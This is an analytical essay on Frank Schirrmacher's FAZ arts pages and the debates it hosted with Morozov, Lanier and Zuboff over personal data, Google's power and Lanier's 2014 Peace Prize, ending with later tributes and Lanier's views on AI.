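Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careful drivers cost an insurer 200 euros a year in claims and careless drivers 400. If there are equally many of each and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone 300. Once the careful drivers install sensors, it can charge them 200, and the price for everyone else rises to 400. A careful driver who refuses the sensor because she values her privacy also pays 400, since the insurer cannot distinguish her from the careless drivers and will suspect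 that she has something to hide. Her privacy used to cost her nothing and now costs 200 euros a year, even though nobody forced her to accept a sensor and each person who brought this about made a sensible decision.

Economists call such a cost to third parties a negative externality, and Morozov compared it to pollution. He concluded that selling one's data is an ethical decision as well as an economic one, and he wanted intellectuals and political parties to make its consequences as vivid as those of wasting energy. His example has flaws, including his claim that half the population is always worse than the average, which is true of the median but often false of the mean. Many people would also think it fair for careless drivers to pay more, since careful drivers had been subsidising them. The argument is much stronger for health insurance, where people often cannot help being a bad risk,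 and for careful drivers who only want privacy.

Morozov's second essay, "Why We Are Allowed to Hate Silicon Valley", followed in November 2013 and is angrier. He gave three reasons. The first was that technology companies put "invisible barbed wire" around people's lives. They promise freedom of movement, but it is the freedom of a released prisoner with an ankle bracelet. A Google car would spare its owner a dreadful commute, but it would also record every journey and might refuse to go somewhere if the driver's face looked too angry or tired. Google would not even have to use this power, because people who know it exists will behave differently.

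His second reason was that the industry had made it hard to imagine any other way of organising communications. Anyone who proposed a public alternative risked being accused of wanting to break the internet. Morozov asked his readers to picture a post office run like Gmail. It would abolish stamps and fund itself by opening every letter, scanning the contents, inserting a suitable advertisement and resealing the envelope. People would think this mad, yet they accepted it for email. A defender of Gmail could say that a program scans the messages and no clerk reads them. This makes the scanning less embarrassing for users but does little to reduce the company's power, since it still holds the contents. Morozov exaggerated when he wrote that Silicon Valley had destroyed the ability to imagine alternatives, because anyone who disliked Gmail could pay for another service, although few people did.

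The third reason was a habit of thought. Morozov argued that Silicon Valley assumes everything is connected, so when two pieces of data don't fit together, the answer is to collect a third. He thought the NSA had been encouraged by this example. Borrowing from the Italian philosopher Remo Bodei, he compared the habit to delirium, in which a person cannot filter what comes in and finds patterns in unrelated things. He did not show who had copied whom, and intelligence agencies were intercepting communications in bulk long before Google existed.

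### Who should be paid for data?

Lanier had reached the opposite conclusion about trading data in *Who Owns the Future?*, published the same spring as Morozov's book. Pat Kane (2013) reviewed the two books together for the Independent and treated both men as critical friends who did idealists a service. Lanier and Morozov agreed on the problem, though. Lanier called it the siren server, a powerful computer network that gathers people's data without paying them and concentrates wealth and power in its owner. In an interview with Knowledge@Wharton (*Who Owns the Future?*), he compared Silicon Valley to finance, where whoever has the biggest computer gains an information advantage over everyone else. Schirrmacher had made the same comparison in *Ego*.

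Lanier worried mainly about work. The Publishers Weekly review, *Who Owns the Future?*, summarised his forecast that automation would eventually reach every trade from nursing to taxi-driving, leaving only the owners of siren servers with an income. His favourite example was photography. The blog post *Who own the future by Jaron Lanier* (2014) recounts that Kodak at its height employed more than 140,000 people, whereas Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Lanier argued that those 13 alone could not have been worth a billion dollars, and that the value came from millions of users who had worked for nothing. His point about the unpaid users holds, but the comparison is a little unfair. Kodak made film and cameras, while Instagram relied on cameras made by phone companies, which employ a great many people.

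Lanier wanted people to be paid for the use of their data. Online translation programs draw on human translations, so he thought a translator should get a tiny share whenever a program earns money from their work. The same would go for anyone whose preferences help a company sell something. The Trichordist's *Jaron Lanier on Internet and middle class* quotes a Salon interview in which he hopes that a "universal micro-payment system" would create a new kind of middle class. He extended the idea to government, and one of his interviews with the American broadcaster PBS was headlined "Why Government Should Be Paying You for Your Information".

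Morozov reviewed Lanier's book for the Washington Post in May 2013 and called it eccentric and unconvincing. Lanier had suggested that someone who popularised a dress might earn a little from it, and Morozov (2013) made fun of a future in which people would grow rich by liking, texting and wearing their clothes well. He asked why Amazon should pay its customers for information about their choices when a supermarket does not send them a cheque for choosing one brand of milk over another. The example was a poor one, because supermarkets with loyalty cards do pay for such information, in discounts.

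Morozov had two better objections. The first was that Lanier's scheme would need cameras and databases everywhere, because paying people for every contribution means recording every contribution. Lanier accepted this, and wrote that commercial rights would handle the odd cases of real life better than new digital privacy rights. Morozov also disliked the kind of person the scheme would encourage, who would always be looking for personal trivia to make money from. He called this person the "entrepreneur of the self", a phrase from Michel Foucault that he used again two months later in the FAZ.

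Lanier thought the injustice lay between the company and the person whose data it takes, and a payment can put that right. For Morozov, the person who loses is often a third party, like the driver who refuses an insurer's sensor, and paying other drivers more for their data would only make her position worse. Lanier also thought that if a government had to pay for the data it collects, its budget would set some limit on how much it gathered, whereas Morozov feared that a flourishing market would let the NSA buy data it could no longer steal. Morozov has the stronger argument here, because the NSA's budget is large and Lanier's payments are tiny by design. But Lanier had at least said where a translator's next wage would come from. Morozov proposed his own remedy only later. *il manifesto global* reported that he had proposed expropriating big data, and his 2015 interview with *New Left Review*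 is called *Socialize the Data Centres*.

Schirrmacher published both men and does not seem to have chosen between their remedies. The argument of *Ego* points towards Morozov's. Schirrmacher complained that social life was coming to resemble an auction, and a market in which people earn money from their friendships and their taste in dresses is very close to what he feared. But he also wrote that the computer itself is innocent and that everything depends on who has it in their hands, which leaves open whether control should go to citizens who charge for their data or to a public authority.

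### The Google debate of spring 2014

By the following spring the FAZ was covering platform power, the control a company gains by running the services through which others communicate, search and trade. In early April the paper printed "Angst vor Google" ("Fear of Google"). A few days later it printed a reply, "Die Chancen des Wachstums" ("The Opportunities for Growth"), by Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman. Schmidt warned that "heavy-handed regulation" risked turning Europe into an innovation desert, and he repeatedly mentioned Axel Springer, one of the continent's largest publishers.

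Döpfner (2014) replied directly to Schmidt in the same newspaper with *Letter from Mathias Döpfner, CEO of Axel Springer*, which he said he wrote for the sake of transparency. He feared Google's appetite for data about its users and warned that the temperatures were rising fast. He was hardly neutral, since his newspapers competed with Google for advertising, but few people in Europe had closer experience of the company's power.

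Lanier's web page for *Who Owns the Future?* lists two articles he wrote for the FAZ in these months. "Whoever owns our data will determine our fate" appeared on 24 April and "Die bittere Pille Demokratie" ("The Bitter Pill of Democracy") on 1 June. Morozov contributed "Privatheit wird Diebstahl" ("Privacy Becomes Theft") in May, as part of what the FAZ by then called its digital debate.

The paper published the most ambitious piece, "Dark Google" by Shoshana Zuboff, on 30 April. Zuboff was a retired professor at Harvard Business School. In *Google*, the shortened version in the Irish Times, she recalled asking Schmidt six years earlier how Google would make sure that its interests matched those of its users. She took his answer to mean "trust me; I know best". According to the full essay, he had told her that he and the founders held a special class of shares that protected them from Wall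 Street's short-term pressures. She observed that the shares also protected them from every other kind of pressure.

Zuboff defined privacy as the right to decide what to reveal. She disputed the common view that privacy was eroding, and argued that this right had passed to new owners. In her account, Google had taken it from users without asking, then used its own right to secrecy to hide how it had done so. Her evidence was that Google had scanned the email of students who used its education software, and that its Street View cars had collected data from private wireless networks in Germany while photographing the streets.

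Zuboff then turned, more speculatively, to what Google would do next. She expected the company to go beyond selling targeted advertisements and start to shape what people do. Cars, glasses and thermostats would report where someone was and influence where they went, and restaurants might pay for the car to stop at their door. She placed this in a history taken from the economist Karl Polanyi, who had argued that capitalism depends on treating as goods three things that nobody had produced for sale: human life as labour, nature as real estate, and purchasing power as money. In Zuboff's account, behaviour would be the fourth. Polanyi had also described how societies protected themselves with laws and institutions, and she wanted Europe to do this again.

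She objected to putting any price on people's behaviour, while Lanier wanted them to be paid fairly for it, though neither mentioned this disagreement. She counted among the warning signs Google's hiring in 2012 of Ray Kurzweil, whom Schirrmacher had written about at the start of his 2000 manifesto.

The essay spread quickly. In *Shoshanna Zuboff*, Gurstein (2014) sent it to an internet governance mailing list on 3 May and wrote that the discussion was "roiling Europe and beyond". He also forwarded an attack by Benjamin Bratton, a theorist who had worked for Yahoo. Bratton agreed that Google's political power deserved a relentless debate, but thought Zuboff degraded that debate with "sloppy and fearful analogies".

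Weiß quoted Bratton with pleasure. In *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch*, Weiß (2014) accused the paper of campaigning against Google and other digital companies, and of publishing the campaign in English to get the European Union to regulate them. Weiß argued that the paper could count on applause from other arts pages when it published in German, but would have to face people who knew the subject in English, where debate was less provincial.

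The charge of provincialism is hard to sustain against a newspaper that had given Google's chairman space to answer its criticism, and whose main contributors that spring included two Americans and a Belarusian. It had also been publishing Morozov in English since the previous summer. Calling the coverage a campaign is closer to the truth. The FAZ printed one article by Schmidt and at least three against his company, not counting Lanier's, and as a newspaper it had its own commercial reasons to dislike Google. Even Jakob Augstein, an admirer, calls it a deeply political project in his foreword to *Reclaim Autonomy* (2017), where he credits Schirrmacher with turning his feuilleton into a workbench for the criticism of the digital age. Newspapers are entitled to such projects, and Schmidt evidently thought this one important enough to answer.

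## Tributes in 2014 and what came after

The German book trade chose Lanier for its Peace Prize on 5 June 2014, as Knies (2014) reported in *Jaron Lanier Wins German Book Trade's Peace Prize* on the website of Microsoft, Lanier's employer. Schirrmacher called the prize "eminently political". He died of a heart attack a week later, on 12 June, at the age of 54, while the debate about Google was still going on in his pages.

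### Obituaries

The Süddeutsche Zeitung published its obituary the same day. Its three writers, including Andrian Kreye, named Lanier and Morozov among the kindred spirits Schirrmacher had recognised early. They wrote that he gave these people the kind of space and continuous presence that writers normally get only in academic journals, but edited them with a journalist's instincts. Edge translated part of the obituary.

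That fits Morozov, who had a column and also wrote long essays. It is harder to confirm for Lanier. In October, Hans Riebsamen wrote in the FAZ's local section that Lanier had published regularly in the feuilleton since Schirrmacher discovered him a decade earlier, but the two FAZ articles on Lanier's own list both date from spring 2014. Riebsamen's article is in *Friedenspreis 2014* (2014), a press digest from the Börsenverein des Deutschen Buchhandels, the booksellers' association that awards the prize.

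On 13 June the FAZ printed short tributes by four Americans, which Edge republished five days later as *Maybe he was the only true futurist-humanist* (Brockman, Lanier and colleagues, 2014). Lanier wrote three sentences, saying that the whole contemporary world was missing "one of its essential voices" and that those left behind had to find a way to go on without an irreplaceable companion. He did not mention anything he and Schirrmacher had argued about.

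George Dyson's tribute is more informative because he quoted from Schirrmacher's emails. In 2009 Schirrmacher asked him whether the financial crisis was the first event in which the machines had taken over. Schirrmacher had just had lunch with the German finance minister, who told him that for five days nobody could explain what was happening. He was evidently already thinking about the main idea of *Ego*, four years before he published it. In another email he wrote that people were surrendering before the machines took over, in the tone of inevitability that Lanier had asked him to drop.

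The Guardian's *Frank Schirrmacher obituary* (2014), published on 17 June, includes a tribute from Morozov. He told the newspaper that nobody in Europe or the United States could compete with the FAZ's cultural coverage of digital issues, and he credited this entirely to Schirrmacher. He also said Schirrmacher had always been his "spiritual connection" to the Weimar-era Frankfurter Zeitung, which had employed Walter Benjamin and Siegfried Kracauer. The Irish Times' *Visionary editor and critic of digital power* (2014) includes the same remarks.

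The Frankfurter Zeitung was a liberal daily that the Nazis closed in 1943, and some of its former journalists helped to found the FAZ six years later. In the 1920s Kracauer was an editor in its feuilleton, and Benjamin, a critic and philosopher, wrote for it as a freelance. Kracauer took cinemas, dance troupes and office workers as seriously as other critics took novels, because he thought that a society reveals itself through its amusements and routines. Morozov was crediting Schirrmacher with doing the same for search engines and smartphones. The comparison was generous, and it came from someone to whom the FAZ had given a column. Kracauer also interviewed the office workers he wrote about, whereas Morozov worked mostly from what technologists had published. The claim that the FAZ had no competition leaves out the Süddeutsche, which had joined the same debate robustly, according to Brockman's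 own tribute.

People who had worked in Schirrmacher's office remembered him differently. According to the Guardian, he sometimes dictated copy over his colleagues' shoulders, and editors who left in the late 1990s complained that they arrived anxious in the morning and went home relieved. One of them later wrote a crime novel in which badgers eat a murdered character who closely resembles Schirrmacher. Lanier and Morozov, who wrote for him from outside the office, knew his more agreeable side. When a subject excited him, he rang people up ten times a day.

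### The Peace Prize speeches

Lanier received the prize on 12 October in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt, where the first German national assembly had met in 1848. DW's *Jaron Lanier awarded* (2014) reported a thousand guests. Schirrmacher had honoured the novelist Martin Walser there in 1998, and later accused him in the FAZ of toying with antisemitic clichés.

In the official English text of the speeches, Peace Prize of the German Book Trade (2014), Lanier accepted the award on behalf of digital activists and idealists everywhere, and also "in honor of the life" of Schirrmacher, whom he called a fountain of light. He dedicated the speech to his father, who had died while Lanier was writing it. Two newspapers reported instead that he had dedicated the speech or the prize to Schirrmacher.

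The speech's section on peace extends his old complaint about the hive mind. Lanier argued that people, like wolves, can live as individuals or in packs, and that they don't notice when a switch inside them flips. He feared that the internet, with its flash mobs and sudden crazes, could flip it for many people at once. His mother came from Vienna and had lost many relatives in the Holocaust, and he said the Nazis had proved that a modern, technical outlook is no protection against evil. He wanted everyone to belong to so many different groups, like a sports fan with ties to both teams, that the groups could not line up against one another. He had once hoped that computer networks would make this happen, but social networks had sorted people into groups for advertisers.

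Lanier also answered Schirrmacher's old worry that software would soon predict what people do. He said that a camera and an algorithm can predict where a moving finger will be in a moment, but only until the finger hits a wall. He argued that companies that rely on such predictions do very well for a while, then fail and are shocked every time, as lenders are when they run out of people to lend to.

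He then called for a new humanism, which he defined as a belief in people "in the form of a rejection of artificial intelligence". He meant that people can always regard a supposedly intelligent algorithm as a tool, and that they should, but he did not want to ban any program or robot. His practical reason was that the machines depend on a hidden crowd, such as the unpaid translators discussed in *Who Owns the Future?*. A translation service has to scan their new work every day to keep up with the news. His philosophical reason was that "without people, computers are just space heaters making patterns", because a computer needs somebody to perceive it in order to be real.

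Lanier's practical reason has lasted better than the view of technology around it. He said that the old plan for artificial intelligence, in which programs would write the books and drive the trucks, had never worked out. That was fair in 2014 but is wrong now. But the later systems also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so his question about who should be paid for it has become more pressing. His philosophical reason proves less than he wanted, because a computer that opens the gates of a dam will flood the valley even if nobody is looking at the screen. Lanier admitted that nobody could prove that people are more than machines, and invited technologists to pretend to believe it and see how it felt.

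Martin Schulz, a German Social Democrat and president of the European Parliament, gave the speech in Lanier's honour. He quoted the sentence from Schirrmacher's 2000 manifesto that introduced Lanier as one of America's cyber-gurus, and asked the audience to guess how old it was. In 2000 Schirrmacher had presented Lanier as a prophet of thinking machines, but the quotation made Schirrmacher look like an early supporter of Lanier's criticism.

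Much of Schulz's speech was closer to Morozov than to Lanier. He warned that an algorithm might raise the health premiums of people who refused to wear sensors, and demanded that nobody suffer for opting out. He said no app would solve the problem. He called for a charter of fundamental digital rights, stronger antitrust and data protection law, seals of quality for digital products and an ethics panel for new technology. Jörg Häntzschel wrote in the Süddeutsche Zeitung that these proposals were well meant but unworldly, and that he would much rather have heard Schirrmacher give the speech. The legal proposals were less unworldly than they sounded, since the European Union did tighten its data protection law two years later.

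### Objections to the prizewinner

Florian Cramer objected to the award on the blog of the cultural magazine Merkur. According to the Tagesspiegel and the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, he found it ironic that booksellers were honouring a man who had tried all his life to free computers from the dominance of written language. Lanier had long hoped that virtual reality would let people communicate without symbols, much as cuttlefish change their shape and colour. Lanier's speech does not contradict Cramer, because Lanier valued a book as one person's commitment to a point of view rather than for its language. He also said he was charmed by the idea of books that would one day connect to virtual worlds.

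The Tagesspiegel mentioned two further charges without saying who had made them: that Lanier offered only technical solutions, and that he was anything but a sharp critic of digital capitalism. The first is about half right. The only remedy he described in any detail was the system of tiny payments for data, which he traced back to the computing pioneer Ted Nelson in the 1960s, and he said that thinking about privacy is useful only if it leads to changes in the code. But he presented the payments as an idea to be tested that might prove untenable, and he also defended copyright, trade unions and drivers' licences against companies that treated them as obstacles.

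In his speech, Lanier strongly criticised the damage done by capitalism but was mild about the owners. He said that the sharing economy had brought the insecurity of the slums to rich countries, and that the owners of the biggest computers kept the profits while everybody else carried the risks. He then assured his audience that he was not "anti-corporate", had sold a company to Google and particularly liked big technology firms. Lucas, in *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, describes *Who Owns the Future?* as in part a plan for saving capitalism and its middle class, and the speech supports this description. Lanier wanted incomes to form a bell curve, with most people in the middle, and claimed that an honest measurement of anything real should produce one. But many things, including the sizes of cities and earthquakes, don't follow a bell curve, and incomes were skewed long before computers existed.

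The jury's case for the prize was also open to question. According to *Peace Prize for Internet critic Jaron Lanier* (2014), the jury honoured a pioneer who had "always recognised" the risks of the digital world. But Lanier told Die Welt the day before the ceremony that he had long believed free music would be good for everyone, and had changed his mind. In the FAZ's local section, Riebsamen offered a simpler explanation for the choice. He thought the booksellers and Lanier had a common enemy in Amazon.

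### Morozov and the older kinds of capitalism

Three months later, in a January 2015 interview with New Left Review, Morozov raised the same suspicion more generally. He complained that critics treated Silicon Valley as if it were separate from the rest of the economy. Many of its European opponents, he said, "just represent older kinds of capitalism", such as publishing firms and banks. He thought that German carmakers and media companies had good reason to fear Google and were pressing politicians to break it up. He thought this might slow Google down a little, but did not expect it to do citizens much good.

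Morozov said in the same interview that he had changed his mind. He had once been more or less a social democrat who looked for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook, but now he asked who should own the data and the infrastructure that collects it. He thought breaking up the companies was the wrong remedy, because a search engine improves with every search and a social network with every member, so one large provider will usually serve people better than five small ones. He also dismissed the idea of a European Google, because Google would still have the data even if a government spent a dozen billion dollars on a better search algorithm.

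Morozov saw three possibilities. The companies can go on collecting everything. Citizens can own their data and sell it, which he identified as Lanier's model and rejected, as he had in his 2013 review. Or citizens can own their data without being able to sell it. Companies would then pay a licence fee to use parts of it, and towns could also use it, for example to send buses where people are waiting. Morozov preferred this third option and said the state would have to enforce it but need not run it.

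The interviewer asked Morozov whether he was telling people to give up, since the old firms were at least resisting. Morozov answered that the proposals from Brussels and Berlin were misguided or half-baked. His own proposal, a single pool of data about everybody, was not much more developed. Such a pool would tempt every police force and intelligence service, and he granted that too many legal safeguards could make it useless. He also said that no European government had the will to try it.

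Morozov did not mention the FAZ here, but his remark about publishers describes a good part of the debate he had joined there. Mathias Döpfner of Axel Springer and the owners of the FAZ both stood to gain from a weaker Google, though this does not make Döpfner's complaints about its power false. Their interest affects the solutions they would support more than their account of the problem. A publisher can be expected to want a fairer share of the advertising money, but has little reason to want data taken off the market altogether, because newspapers' websites also use it to sell advertisements.

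However, the FAZ had printed Morozov's attack on the trade in personal data. He dated his interest in that trade to the summer and autumn of 2013, when he was writing his two long essays for Schirrmacher. He therefore began to develop his later position in a newspaper that, by his own account, belonged to the older kind of capitalism.

### The conference and the book

One German essay that Morozov wrote after Schirrmacher's death appeared in the paperback *Reclaim Autonomy* (Suhrkamp, 2017) rather than in the FAZ. The book came out of a one-day conference that the Rudolf Augstein Foundation, named after the founder of the magazine Der Spiegel, held in Schirrmacher's memory in the autumn of 2016. Morozov, Schulz and the computer scientist Constanze Kurz took part. Jakob Augstein, the publisher of the left-wing weekly Freitag, edited the book, which also has a text by Shoshana Zuboff but nothing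 by Lanier.

Morozov's essay, "Big Tech und die Krise des Finanzkapitalismus" ("Big Tech and the Crisis of Financial Capitalism"), explains why politicians did so little. As Augstein summarises it in his foreword, the technology companies had built a kind of private welfare system. They gave people free or very cheap services and lived on their data, while investors tolerated billions in losses in the hope of a later monopoly. After the financial crisis, many towns could no longer pay for services they had once provided. A town that could not afford its buses had good reason to let Uber in and was unlikely to oppose it. The essay adds an explanation missing from the 2015 interview, in which Morozov had blamed the lack of alternatives mostly on neoliberal governments and lobbyists.

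Augstein claimed Schirrmacher, or at least his project, for the left. He recalled that Der Spiegel once asked Schirrmacher whether being called left-wing would insult him. Schirrmacher said no. Although he had changed a good deal since 2002, he said that he had not, and that he had merely witnessed a way of thinking that privatised profits and left the public with the debts.

The foreword also retells an article Schirrmacher wrote in 2010, when an Icelandic volcano erupted and air traffic over Europe stopped. The authorities had no measurements of the ash, only a computer simulation from Britain, and Schirrmacher concluded that officials had been left to act like algorithms. The example is weaker than Augstein thinks, because people had written the rule that aircraft must avoid any ash and changed it within a week.

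Kreye reviewed the book in the Süddeutsche Zeitung in February 2018. In the English version on Edge, *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, Kreye (2018) called the project honourable precisely because Schirrmacher's spirit and legacy were "very conspicuously diminished" in the FAZ's own feuilleton. Kreye ran the rival arts section and gave no examples, so his word alone does not establish this. His claim gets some support from the fact that a foundation and a publisher from outside the FAZ organised the conference and the book. Kreye also thought that nobody could inherit Schirrmacher's role, because the debates had moved on. In the pioneering days a critic could read a wonderful or a terrible future into new technology, and Schirrmacher had done both. By 2018, Kreye wrote, digital conferences were dealing with "a brutal present".

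Lanier continued to argue about artificial intelligence. His website lists a Guardian interview from November 2022, headlined with the claim that extinction was "on the table", and another from March 2023, in which he said the danger of AI was its power to drive people insane. He had expressed the same fear in his Frankfurt speech, where he attributed the trouble to what people do to one another with the machines. The site also lists a research paper on building virtual worlds by typing instructions to an AI system, the sort of use he had in mind when he told the booksellers to treat every algorithm as a tool.
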